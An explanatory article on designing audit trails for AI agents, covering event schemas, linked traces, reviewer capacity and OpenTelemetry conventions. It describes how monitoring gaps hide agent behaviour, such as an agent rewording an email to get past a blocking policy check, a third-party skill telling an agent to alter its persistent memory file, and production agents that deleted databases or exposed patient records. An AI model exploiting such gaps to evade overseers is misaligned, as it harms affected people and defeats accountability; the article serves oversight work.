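# Audit trails for AI agents that produce more logs than people can read

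## What an audit trail is and who relies on it

An audit trail is a record that lets a third party later reconstruct what a system did, check those actions against the rules in force and work out who was responsible. Accountants relied on such records long before software existed. Audit trails are now also needed for AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools that let them query databases, edit files, send messages and make payments without a person approving each step. Agents write records much faster than people can read them, so a company can have a complete log and still have nobody who can account for what is in it.

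*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary case in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email on behalf of an employee. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed private information. The company has to establish what happened, whether its rules permitted it, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues judge that most deployed agent systems would not let a company answer these questions with confidence, although their own survey consists of security scans of six open-source projects and does not cover commercial deployments.

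Even what happened can be hard to establish from a log. Suppose an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewords the message and tries again, and an employee approves the second version. If the log has only two entries, one for reading the customer records and one for sending the email, an auditor cannot tell whether the email was routine or a way around the block.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) continue the email case with records made up for teaching, this time to check a claim about permission. A firm states that a person approves every external email. Its written policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before each email with an attachment goes out. A grant is a permission that the firm's authorization server issues, and it must name the recipient and the attachment. For one email, the agent's log holds a confirmation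 from its own chat window under an employee's account, and the mail gateway's log confirms delivery to a press address, but the authorization server's log holds no grant. If the server's log is complete, that email broke the policy and contradicts the firm's claim. For another email, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour in a storage migration. Zhao and colleagues call this case "undecidable" because a grant may have existed and been lost with the log.

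Responsibility usually runs along a chain. An employee asks for something, an agent decides how to do it, the agent loads a skill (a packaged set of instructions or code, often from a third party), the skill calls a tool, and the tool calls an outside service. Nian and colleagues describe a log that captures one agent's call to an outside service but omits the other agent that delegated the task, so the auditor can see who executed the action but not who started it. Zhao and colleagues add that even a full set of records does not establish what the approving employee understood or who bears legal responsibility.

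### Runs, events, transcripts and traces

An agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which Shi and DiFranzo (2026) call the harness in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. The harness holds the credentials, passes the model's proposed actions to outside systems and keeps the record. Whether an agent leaves a usable trail therefore depends largely on the harness, and a company can improve the trail without changing the model.

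A run is one agent's execution of one task, in this case everything from the employee's request to the sent email. An event is one recorded step within a run, such as a model call, a tool call, an approval or a handoff to another agent. The transcript is the full text of the run: instructions, model output, recorded reasoning, tool calls and their results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the mail gateway's delivery record is better evidence of what an agent sent than the agent's closing message.

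The terms "trace" and "span" come from the monitoring of ordinary software, where one request may pass through many services. A span records one timed operation, with a name, a start, an end and its own identifier. A trace is the linked set of spans for one piece of work. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, part of the documentation of an open standard for monitoring data, explains the linking with three spans that share a trace identifier. The first, "hello", has no parent, and the other two have its identifier in their parent field, so software can rebuild the hierarchy even when the spans come from different machines. For the email, the first span would cover the whole run, with child spans for the customer lookup, the model calls and the sending.

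The terms "transcript" and "trace" are used loosely. Anthropic treats them as synonyms, and hamel.dev's *Q: What is a trace?* (2025) points out that vendors of monitoring tools define traces and spans differently from one another. The distinction is worth keeping because software can quickly search the structured fields of a trace, but a transcript is prose that a person or a model has to read.

### Why a debugging log is not an audit trail

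In OpenTelemetry, a span's default status is "unset", which means the operation finished without an error. The span for the email that disclosed private data would have this status, since the software worked and the mail server accepted the message. Debugging logs exist to find out whether software worked, so an engineer looking through them for faults would pass over this span.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a deployment in which agents carried out identity checks for a consumer-credit product. Each tool call left a log entry that was good enough for debugging but lacked the identifier of the customer's case, so an auditor who started with a refused applicant could not trace the refusal back to the documents and policy checks behind it. The team fixed this by adding the case identifier to every tool call, which let internal audit reconstruct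 the full chain of calls for any case. To do this, they had to alter every tool that had not been built to accept the identifier. The paper is a consultancy's account of one system that it deployed itself, but any company that logs each component separately can expect the same problem.

According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), investigators use ordinary tracing to reconstruct a request's path across services, but they need an agent's audit trail to reconstruct the path of a decision. That path may include prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, policy decisions and delegations.

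An auditor needs some information from outside the agent's run. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to approvals, waivers and the people who gave them. It gives the example of a bank whose mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product, leading to a complaint months later. The bank must find out which version of the model was live that day, which prompt templates and settings were active, who had approved the release and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. Many organisations keep those facts in configuration files, release logs and email threads. The proposed trail would bring them into one sequence, though the paper cautions that a sequence establishes only that one event followed another, not that the first caused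 the second. The bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got bad advice.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and a system reaches it when an auditor can work out whether it broke any policy and, if so, who or what was responsible. A system has auditability if it records, keeps and makes available enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing behaviour from the evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which they divide into five dimensions, from the recovery of individual actions to the integrity of the evidence.

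A system can be auditable while almost no auditing takes place. Suppose a company's agents complete 2,000 runs a day, each run leaves 150 events, and four reviewers can read about 25 runs a day between them. Even if all 300,000 daily events are accurate and complete, making the system fully auditable, the reviewers read only about one run in 80. If they choose at random, the run that sent the email has a 98.75% chance of going unread until the recipient complains. Reviewers can also read every available record and still be unable to settle what happened, as in Zhao and colleagues' case of the lost server log.

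Once a complaint arrives, log volume matters much less. The investigator has a recipient and a date, and can go straight to the run if the records are linked. Guda and colleagues make this point formally: when every event carries a case identifier, the work needed to reconstruct a case depends on the number of events in that case, not on the size of the archive. An investigator looking for unreported harm has no identifier to start from, so the result depends on which of the 2,000 runs they choose to open.

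Researchers define accountability differently. An auditor working alone could satisfy Nian and colleagues' definition, even if no one had to act on the finding. Shi and DiFranzo follow the political scientist Mark Bovens, who considers an actor accountable when it must answer to a forum that can question it, judge it and require correction or some other consequence. A log can provide evidence for that process but cannot replace it. The thesis of Nian and colleagues holds under either definition, since a forum cannot judge without evidence, but under the stricter one a company could be fully auditable without being accountable. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. They found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37, ways to recover from a wrong action in two, and a way for people to challenge an action in one. They chose the documents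 for their detail about the harness, and companies may have controls they don't publish, so the counts are weak evidence of how common such controls are. But they suggest that people who build and describe agents pay far more attention to recording actions than to answering for them.

### Who reads the trail

Shi and DiFranzo set out what developers, operators, auditors, users and affected third parties each need from a record. With a security team and a regulator among the readers, the needs in the email case look roughly like this:

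| Reader | Question about the email | What the trail must supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator, who runs the agents day to day | Is this still happening, and should the agent stop? | Current warning signs and the status of cases already passed to a person |
| Security team | Did an outsider steer the agent? | What the agent read before it acted, which credentials it used, which other agents it reached |
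| Internal auditor | Did the run comply with the policy in force that day? | The policy version, the permissions and the approvals |
| Regulator | Can the company demonstrate this from its own records? | Evidence tied to the individual decision, with protection against later changes |
| Injured party | What did the agent disclose about me, and who will put it right? | The action, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation and a route to correction |

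An auditor and a security team can look at the same run and reach different conclusions. In the credit deployment, the policy document store still contained an outdated version, so the agents kept demanding extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. No attacker was involved and no component failed. Guda and colleagues report that internal audit caught the problem but adversarial testing missed it. The regulator's interest in that system was narrower and stricter, because US credit law requires a lender to tell a refused applicant which factors it actually considered. If the record omits those factors, the lender is legally exposed even when the refusal was sound.

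The injured party needs the least from an audit trail and is often served worst. In the email case, the recipient noticed the disclosure and complained, but the data may belong to a customer who knows nothing about it. Shi and DiFranzo observe that an operator can hold a complete technical trace while the affected person has not been notified and has no identifier to quote in a complaint. Handing over the transcript would disclose the customer records that the agent read a second time. A short summary avoids that but may leave out evidence the person needs to challenge what happened. Shi and DiFranzo propose separate views for separate readers, all connected to the same action identifier and source record, so that a customer's one-page account and an auditor's full file can be traced to the same event.

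### From the record to the reader

A company like the one in the illustration needs six steps to get from 300,000 daily events to a person who can answer for one of them. It first records each event with enough fields to reconstruct the action. It then protects the records against gaps and alteration, including by the team that runs the agents, and decides what to keep in full and for how long. The order matters up to this point because, as Nian and colleagues note, nobody can later recover a field that the system never captured. The fourth step is sampling, in which the company chooses which stored runs its four reviewers will read. Automated reviewers, some of them language models, then check the other runs and flag any that may break a rule. Finally, in triage, people sort the flagged runs, dismiss false alarms and act on the rest, which uses up part of the same capacity of 25 runs a day.

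## Why logs written for human operators fail when agents write them

An operator usually opens a log because something has broken and reads the few lines around the fault, but an auditor looking for unreported harm may have to read everything. The illustrative company's 2,000 daily runs produce 300,000 events. If each event takes 30 seconds to review, one person can read 960 in an eight-hour day without breaks. Reading everything would take 313 people, and the company's four reviewers can cover only 1.3% of the events.

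The calculation is a single line:

people needed = runs per day × events per run × seconds per event ÷ 28,800

The last figure is the number of seconds in eight hours. The company is invented, so its run length and reading speed are assumptions, but published work gives some idea of the plausible range.

Many real runs are shorter than 150 events. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) draws on failed runs with a median length of about 33 steps for hand-built systems and 10 for algorithm-generated ones. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey in which 68% of deployers restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. A step in these sources may correspond to several events in an audit trail.

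Reading can also take much longer than 30 seconds an event. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four people with experience of software engineering and log debugging marked the errors in 148 agent traces, which contained 1,987 spans, or about 13 each. *MAADBench* (2026) puts the first annotator's time at 35 minutes a trace on average, followed by four checking rounds of 20 minutes each. The first pass works out at about 156 seconds a span. Annotators had to classify, locate and explain each error, which takes longer than deciding whether a run looks suspicious. Thirty seconds is therefore a reasonable estimate for skimming but a low one for careful judgement.

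With the illustrative 2,000 runs a day, the result changes as follows:

| Events per run | Seconds per event | People needed to read everything | Share that four people can read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 30 | 313 | 1.3% |
| 150 | 10 | 105 | 3.8% |
| 150 | 156 | 1,625 | 0.25% |
| 33 | 30 | 69 | 5.8% |
| 10 | 30 | 21 | 19% |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 58% |

The four reviewers cover more than half of the events only when runs are very short and they skim. To read every event at 150 events per run, each reviewer would have to spend less than 0.4 seconds per event.

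### Failures that more readers would not cure

Even if the company hired 313 readers, several problems would remain, because they come from what the log contains and how the company divides it up.

Free text is hard to query. An auditor may want a list of last month's external emails that were sent without approval. If approvals appear only in transcripts, one employee may have written "approved", another "fine by me" and a third "go ahead". A search for "approved" will miss two of these and will also return "not yet approved" and the agent's own guess that someone has probably approved the message. Readers could find the answer by going through the month's transcripts, but they would have to reread them for the next question. *AgentTrace* (2026) proposes logging agents through a fixed schema for similar reasons. The readers' own findings can also end up as free text because, according to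 *Annotrace* (2026), popular monitoring platforms such as LangSmith and Langfuse record and display traces but do not support structured annotation by people.

A structured log can still omit details an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues distinguish the share of relevant actions that appear in a record from the share of each action that an auditor can reconstruct. A log that records every database call but leaves out the query and the returned data scores 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, an auditor cannot determine whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries there are.

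Filtering by severity can also miss serious failures. Logging software labels entries with levels such as "info", "warning" and "error", and operators commonly set their alerts on errors. For an agent's tool call, the level usually depends only on whether the call worked, like the status of the span for the email that disclosed private data. Deshpande and colleagues include a case in which a model provider rejected a call because of a rate limit. An error filter would find this failure because it produced an error message, and the annotators rated its impact as medium. In another case, the agent wrote that it would pass a task to a search agent, but its code only printed the task, so the search never happened. An error filter would miss this failure because the code ran normally, although the annotators rated its impact as high.

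Those were failures to complete a task, but a harmful action can also finish without an error. Stein cites agents in production that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

Retries, refusals and approvals often leave no entry of their own, as with the email that a policy check first blocked. Nian and colleagues propose measuring the share of a run's phases that the record covers and the total length of the phases it misses. The length matters because a record that covers nine of ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand. As with the lost server log, a missing entry does not prove that nothing happened. Markers at the start and end of each phase might show whether anything did, though Nian and colleagues treat the problem as open.

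Even a complete list of an agent's actions may not establish who authorised them. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a tool history can show that an agent sent a message without showing which request covered that recipient or which company policy allowed it. Valid credentials don't prove authorisation either. An employee who tells an agent to "update the project" has not authorised it to edit a colleague's record, but single sign-on may let it do so anyway, and the log then contains a valid login and a successful edit. Recording more detail when the agent acts solves only part of the problem. Aegis, a tool by some of the same researchers as *Auditable Agents*, intercepts an agent's tool calls and logs the full arguments, output and policy decision for each. It also records the session and the component that made the call, but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

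Finally, harm can be spread over many runs that each look harmless, for example through an agent's memory. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and found a skill with instructions for the agent to change a file that influences its behaviour in later sessions. The run that adds a line to such a file may look like routine maintenance, and a later run that follows the line may look like an agent respecting its user's preferences. Stein also describes how many financial agents could cause a liquidity crisis by making withdrawals at the same time, but adds that such large-scale harms remain mostly theoretical.

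Reading every run does not solve this if the runs are divided among many readers. Suppose that 20 of the day's 2,000 runs each send a small part of a customer file to the same outside address. With 313 readers, each sees six or seven runs. If the company distributes the runs at random, there is roughly a 60% chance that no reader gets more than one of the 20. A query that counts messages by recipient would find the pattern at once, as long as every run records the recipient in the same field.

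### Traces for debugging, not for answering

Shi and DiFranzo argue that existing traces serve debugging before they serve anyone who has to answer for an action. Their evidence is the set of 63 public documents described earlier. They collected documents from 2020 onwards, among them technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks as well as research papers. Each had to describe a system that could do more than return a single piece of text, in enough detail to assess at least two functions of the harness. One person then coded each function as clearly present, partly present, unclear or absent. The main counts were:

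| Function | Present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Three rows add up to 62 because the coder judged the function not applicable to one document. The pattern held for both the research papers and the other documents. Traces were clearly present in 28 of the 46 papers and 9 of the 17 other documents. A way to challenge an action was clearly present in none of the papers and only one of the other documents, a general framework for contestable AI that did not describe an agent in operation.

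The size of the gap depends on the coding rules. A document counted as "present" for traces if it described an explicit history of events. For checkpoints, it had to describe a pause or review before a consequential action, and a general statement that a human was "in the loop" counted only as "partial". When "present" and "partial" are combined, traces appear in 60 documents, checkpoints in 46, recovery in 40 and a way to challenge an action in 29. The order is the same, but the differences are much smaller. Shi and DiFranzo also report no second coder, so nobody has tested whether another reader would separate "present" from "partial" in the same way.

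The coding scheme also had no field for the purpose of a trace. The claim that debugging comes first is therefore Shi and DiFranzo's interpretation of the documents, and the counts support it only indirectly. The interpretation is plausible because most of the documents were research papers, and researchers need traces to reproduce failures and score tasks. Establishing whether companies' private logs have the same bias would require studies of working deployments.

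### A security scan as indirect evidence

Nian and colleagues report that a scan of code from six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, produced 617 security findings. The scanner classed 269 of these as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tool functions that accept input from the language model without checking it, which could let an attacker run commands or extract data.

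*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that reads an agent's Python code and configuration files without running the agent. Among other checks, it traces whether data from an untrusted source, such as a function's parameters, can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query or a system command. On the team's own benchmark of 42 known flaws, the scanner found 40 and raised six false alarms.

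These security findings don't measure the quality of an audit trail. A project can check every input and keep no useful log, or keep an excellent log of a tool that accepts any input. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the findings are proxy evidence and argue that security is a prerequisite for auditability. Their argument has some merit, since an attacker who can run commands through a tool may also be able to alter a log on the same machine. But Nian and colleagues also relied on their own judgement to assign each category of security finding to a dimension of auditability.

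The raw total is an uncertain measure even of security. *AgentLens* (2026) notes that a flaw found by reading code may never be triggered when the code runs. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, it produced 680 raw findings, and automated triage classed 615 of them as likely false positives. Many of those reflected a deliberate design choice in OpenClaw, so the same rate may not apply to the six projects. The scan of those six supports only the conclusion that public agent code often lacks basic protections. Their logs would have to be examined directly to find out whether they record approvals, retries or delegated authority.

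### Agents that act more than they read

Gaps in a log matter more when an agent can change things outside its own session. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, measured the shift toward such agents by studying tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects agents to tools. The study covers 177,436 publicly listed tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen human validators labelled 100 tools each and agreed with 81% of the model's classifications.

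Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study, gives a starting share of 24%, but the trend is the same. "Use" here means downloads from two public software registries, and Stein could match download figures to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers that supply the tools. Downloads count installations rather than how often agents call the tools, and Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Action tools made up only 36% of the tools on offer, so a relatively small group of popular tools accounts for the 65%. The figures are good evidence that developers increasingly want agents that act, but weaker evidence of what agents do in companies.

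Stein attributes much of the growth to general-purpose tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. These tools are particularly hard to audit because they may log only a click at a certain position on a page, whereas a dedicated payment tool can log an amount and a recipient. Shi and DiFranzo observe that a browser may register a button labelled "submit" without indicating that pressing it starts a formal process. An auditor would need to see the page as it was at that moment, and have some knowledge of the company's procedures, to work out what the click did.

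### The objection that storage is cheap

One response to all these gaps is to log everything and sort it out later. This has some merit, because a company cannot foresee every question an investigator will ask. Storage is also a minor expense in the illustration. At an assumed five kilobytes each, 300,000 events a day take up 1.5 gigabytes, or about 550 gigabytes a year.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, are more concerned about cost. They consider a bank whose agents verify customers' identities and pull credit histories, and argue that keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would become impractical. They give no volumes or prices, so the claim is hard to check, and it probably does not hold for storage alone at a company as small as the one in the illustration. They also point out that several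 organisations hold the relevant data and do not share it, so the bank could not log everything however much it spent.

Storing a record also doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. In the illustration, four reviewers read about 25 runs a day whether the company keeps its logs for a week or ten years. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. A fuller log might have helped the investigation afterwards, but it could have shortened the exposure only if a person or program had been checking it at the time. Automated checks can do part of that work, but people still have to review the alerts.

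Logging everything also creates a privacy risk. An agent that reads customer records to draft an email leaves those records in its transcript, so a complete archive becomes a second copy of the company's sensitive data, often accessible to different people. Shi and DiFranzo warn that broad logging can expose credentials, private records and employees' activity to developers and auditors who don't need to see them. Only nine of their 63 documents dealt clearly with privacy or surveillance. Nian and colleagues accept that detailed records can conflict with data-protection rules that require companies to collect no more than they need. They suggest selective recording, redaction and encryption, but acknowledge they have not established which of these would still leave enough evidence for an audit.

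## What each event record must contain and how records link together

A company that does not keep everything has to decide which facts it cannot do without. It writes that decision down as an event schema, a fixed list of fields, with agreed names and meanings, that every event record must carry. For an agent that acts on outside systems, the list should include at least these:

| Field | What an auditor needs it for |
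| --- | --- |
| Agent, agent version and model version | Tying the behaviour to software that someone released |
| Parent event | Finding the step that led to this one |
| Principal: the person or agent on whose behalf the agent acts | Following the request back to its source |
| Action and arguments | Establishing what the agent tried to do, and to whom |
| Result | Telling attempts from completed actions |
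| Policy decision | Finding the rule, and the version of it, that allowed or blocked the action |
| Approval | Finding who agreed, and to what |
| Time | Putting events in order |
| Reversibility | Deciding how fast to respond and whether anyone can undo the action |

Several fields in the record are harder to fill in than they look. A model's product name may refer to different versions in different months, so the record needs both the version the agent requested and the version that responded. An approval is of little use unless it links to the exact message or payment the approver saw. Whether an action can be undone may also change over time. A company can cancel a scheduled payment until the bank processes it, so a deadline for undoing the action is more useful than "yes" or "no".

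### The email as five linked records

Five invented event records from a single run illustrate the email case. Sales employee 114 asked the agent to write to a business partner. The company's rule D2 lets an agent read only customer records that belong to the employee it acts for. Rule M4 requires a person to approve any external email from a run that has read a customer record. All five event records carry the same run identifier and list employee 114 as the principal.

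| Field | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 10:02:11 | 10:02:40 | 10:02:58 | 10:09:30 | 10:09:31 |
| Parent | none | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
| Actor | mail agent 2.3 | mail agent 2.3 | mail agent 2.3 | employee 27 | mail agent 2.3 |
| Action | read customer | send email | rewrite email | approve email | send email |
| Arguments | customer 8841 | draft A, to partner | draft A | draft B, to partner | draft B, to partner |
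| Text hash | none | 41c9 | 8e02 | 8e02 | 8e02 |
| Policy decision | allow (D2, version 5) | block (M4, version 3) | no rule applies | no rule applies | allow (M4, version 3) |
| Approval | not needed | missing | not needed | none | R4 |
| Result | one record returned | not sent | draft B | approved | delivered, message 5512 |
| Reversible | nothing changed | nothing changed | yes | until sending | no |

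The hash is a short code that software computes from a text and that changes if anyone alters the text. It lets a query match each email to the approval of that same email:

```
SELECT s.event_id
FROM events s
LEFT JOIN events a
  ON  a.event_id  = s.approval_id
  AND a.action    = 'approve_email'
  AND a.text_hash = s.text_hash
  AND a.recipient = s.recipient
  AND a.time      < s.time
WHERE s.action = 'send_email'
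  AND s.result = 'delivered'
  AND a.event_id IS NULL;
```

The query lists every delivered email without a matching earlier approval. For simplicity, it assumes every email needs approval. It returns nothing for this run. If the agent had changed draft B after employee 27 approved it, the hashes would differ and R5 would appear in the list. A footer added by the mail gateway would also make the hashes differ, so the company has to compute both before the message reaches the gateway.

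A similar query can find runs in which a policy check blocked an email and the agent later delivered another to the same recipient. It would return R2 and R5, and the auditor could see the block, the rewrite and the approval that the two-entry log left out. The auditor still could not tell whether employee 27 knew about the block, because no field records what the approval screen displayed. A company that wants that information would need to add a field for it.

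None of these queries can show whether the email disclosed private information, as the recipient complained. Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to structural policies, which are rules that software can check from recorded fields, such as "this tool requires prior approval". They leave open how to check a rule such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer". The run can therefore satisfy D2 and M4 and still disclose private information, so a person or a model has to read draft B.

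### Scoring a record on five dimensions

Nian and colleagues derive their five dimensions of auditability from the verdict an auditor has to reach. A full verdict names an action, the context in which it happened, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part has its own dimension, with two measures:

| Dimension | Main measure | Companion measure |
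| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions with at least one recorded field | Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of the run's phases that the record reveals | Gap burden: total length of the phases it misses |
| Policy checkability | Structural policy decidability rate: share of rules that the record can settle | Audit detection latency: time from a violation until the record reveals it |
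| Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness: share of relevant actions with a full chain of responsibility | Attribution chain depth: average number of links recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Integrity strength: four levels, from no protection to signed records | Verification cost: time needed to check the whole record |

Suppose the two-entry log contains only R1 and R5, each reduced to actor, action and time. Four of the run's five events are relevant actions (R3 is excluded because rewriting a draft has no outside effect), so action coverage is 2/4, or 50%. If an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct an action, including arguments and result, record fidelity is 3/5, or 60%. If each event counts as its own phase, phase coverage is 2/5 and the gap burden is three steps. An auditor can settle neither D2 nor M4 from the log, so decidability is zero. Attribution completeness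 is also zero, because the log identifies the agent but not employee 114. R1 and R5 have one link each and R2 and R4 have none, so the average chain depth across the four actions is half a link. The five full records score 100% on all of these rates.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when it meets a threshold on each of seven of their ten measures. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, describe how good or laborious an audit is rather than whether one is possible. Each company sets its own thresholds, and the paper gives no guidance on how high they should be. The team also does not measure all five dimensions on a single deployed system.

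The denominators are a weak point because a company decides for itself which actions are relevant, and by the paper's convention a run with no relevant actions scores 100% for coverage. The denominators also count what really happened, whether or not it was logged, so a company can't calculate them from the log alone. It needs an independent count, such as the number of scripted actions in a test or the number of messages that passed through its mail gateway.

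### One missing field can defeat a whole class of rules

The decidability measure rests on the earlier proposition that a rule is undecidable if a field it requires is missing from every relevant entry, including entries for any other step that could supply the field, such as an approval. This follows because a verdict needs each required field to appear in at least one of those entries.

Suppose the illustrative company leaves approvals out of its schema. R4 disappears, and R5 loses its pointer to it. R5 still contains the agent, the recipient, the hash and the delivery, but M4 requires approval. None of the roughly 110 million events that the company records each year can show whether this email, or any other to which M4 applies, was approved. The company also can't check compliance with its rules on large payments, deleted files and changes to customer accounts, if they also require approval.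 By comparison, the authorization server's lost log in Zhao and colleagues' case left undecided only the emails from a single hour.

Because the condition requires the field to be missing from *every* relevant step, R5 does not have to repeat the approver's name if R4 has it and the two are linked. Without the link, an auditor would find an approval at 10:09:30 and an email at 10:09:31 and have to guess that they belong together. That guess becomes unreliable once several agents send emails in the same minute, so the link should also be a required field.

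Nian and colleagues concede that the result is not deep, and it is easy to overinterpret. A rule does not need all its fields in every run. If a run never reads a customer record, its emails comply with M4 whether or not anyone recorded approvals. Even a record with every field may fail to show whether a run complied, because a value can be wrong. The proposition is most useful for testing a design before any agent runs. A company can write out its rules, list the fields each one requires and check that the schema includes them.

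### How published schemas compare

The AgentTrace logging framework sorts records into three surfaces. The operational surface covers the agent's calls, with their arguments, results and timing. The cognitive surface covers prompts, model output and reasoning, and the contextual surface covers exchanges with outside systems such as databases and web services. This separates what the agent wrote from what it did, so an auditor can compare the agent's description of an email with the request that reached the mail server. The three surfaces do not guarantee a record of who approved the email, so the approver needs a separate field.

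OpenTelemetry has a more widely used set of field names. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls and tool calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name, identifier and version. Both are written for monitoring, whereas *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format specifically for audits. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit one, and submission implies no endorsement. This draft was due to expire on 29 September 2026 unless its author renewed it.

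| Field | OpenTelemetry (April 2026) | Sharif's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent and version | When available | Required |
| Model | Requested and responding model, separately | Optional |
| Parent | The span that started this one | The record immediately before this one |
| Principal | No field | No field |
| Action | Operation and tool name | Action type and tool name |
| Arguments | Off by default | Hash only |
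| Result | Error type; content off by default | One of five outcomes; hash of the response |
| Policy decision | No field | Outcome "denied"; optional policy reference |
| Approval | No field | Escalation to a person; optional "human override" |
| Time | Start and end | Timestamp; optional duration |
| Reversibility | No field | No field |

Neither schema is enough to settle D2, which depends on the principal, or to settle M4 reliably. Sharif's "human override" describes a person's intervention but has no field for the content that person approved. The draft also has a decision type called "approve", but it refers to the agent's own decisions, so an auditor who searched for approvals would find records of agents approving their own payments.

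The draft handles refusals better than OpenTelemetry does. R2 would have the outcome "denied", whereas an OpenTelemetry span may record only that a call succeeded or failed. But if a company exports the records to Syslog, a common format for system logs, an alert set on errors would miss the refusal, because the draft maps "denied" to "notice", a level less severe than a warning.

The two differ most over content. To protect personal data, Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the trail and requires hashes instead. An investigator who already has the email can use the hash to confirm that the agent sent it, but nobody can search the hashes for a recipient. In the earlier illustration, 20 runs each sent part of a customer file to the same outside address. Their texts differed, so their argument hashes would differ too and would not reveal the shared recipient. Under the draft, companies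 that need the raw data must keep it in a separate system, linked by the record's identifier, and would have to search for the recipient there.

Sharif's worked example, a £500 payment, shows how unfinished the draft is. Its six records cover the start of the session, a sanctions check and its response, the agent's decision, the payment call and the end of the session. None of them gives the recipient's account in readable form. The payment call has no response record, although the sanctions check has one, and the session identifier does not follow the format the draft requires.

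### Whether OpenTelemetry's names are stable

Business Tech Navigator reports that the responsible working group has released a stable specification of OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions in a dedicated repository, but the project's own pages do not support this. OpenTelemetry created the repository on 5 May (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Its *Generative AI semantic conventions* page is now just a notice that the conventions have moved there, and in June the repository's front page listed no releases.

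Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the conventions still had no official release on 21 August and had the status "Development". Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* dates the move to June, when version 1.42.0 of the general conventions deprecated the old definitions. Business Tech Navigator may have mistaken the move for a stable release.

Changes to field names make it harder to query several years of records. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry schema replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry also advises that existing logging software on version 1.36 or earlier keep its current version by default. Two agents at the same company may therefore use different names on the same day, and a search for one name would miss the other agent's records. Recording the schema version with every event lets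 a query translate between the names.

Fitting an agent framework to the conventions also takes substantial engineering work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a test in which a team of agents did much of this work. The tool Weaver checked the records against the conventions, and engineers reviewed the plan and the code. A check like Weaver's can catch a misnamed field, but it will not catch a missing approval if the conventions don't require one to be recorded.

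### What disappears when content is off by default

Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, logging software should not capture instructions, messages, model output, or the arguments and results of tool calls unless a company opts in. The project cites storage costs and the privacy risks described earlier.

With these defaults, someone investigating the email case would find a span for the customer lookup, several for model calls and one for sending the email. The spans would show the model, tool names, start and end times and number of tokens (the word fragments that models process), but not the customer, the recipient or anything in the message. The complaint would supply some of the missing details, and the investigator could use the time the email was sent to match it to a run. But investigators could not search these spans for leaks that no one has reported.

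The security team would be worse off because it needs to know what the agent read, and recording retrieved documents and search queries is also opt-in. Turning on recording after an incident doesn't recover this data from earlier runs.

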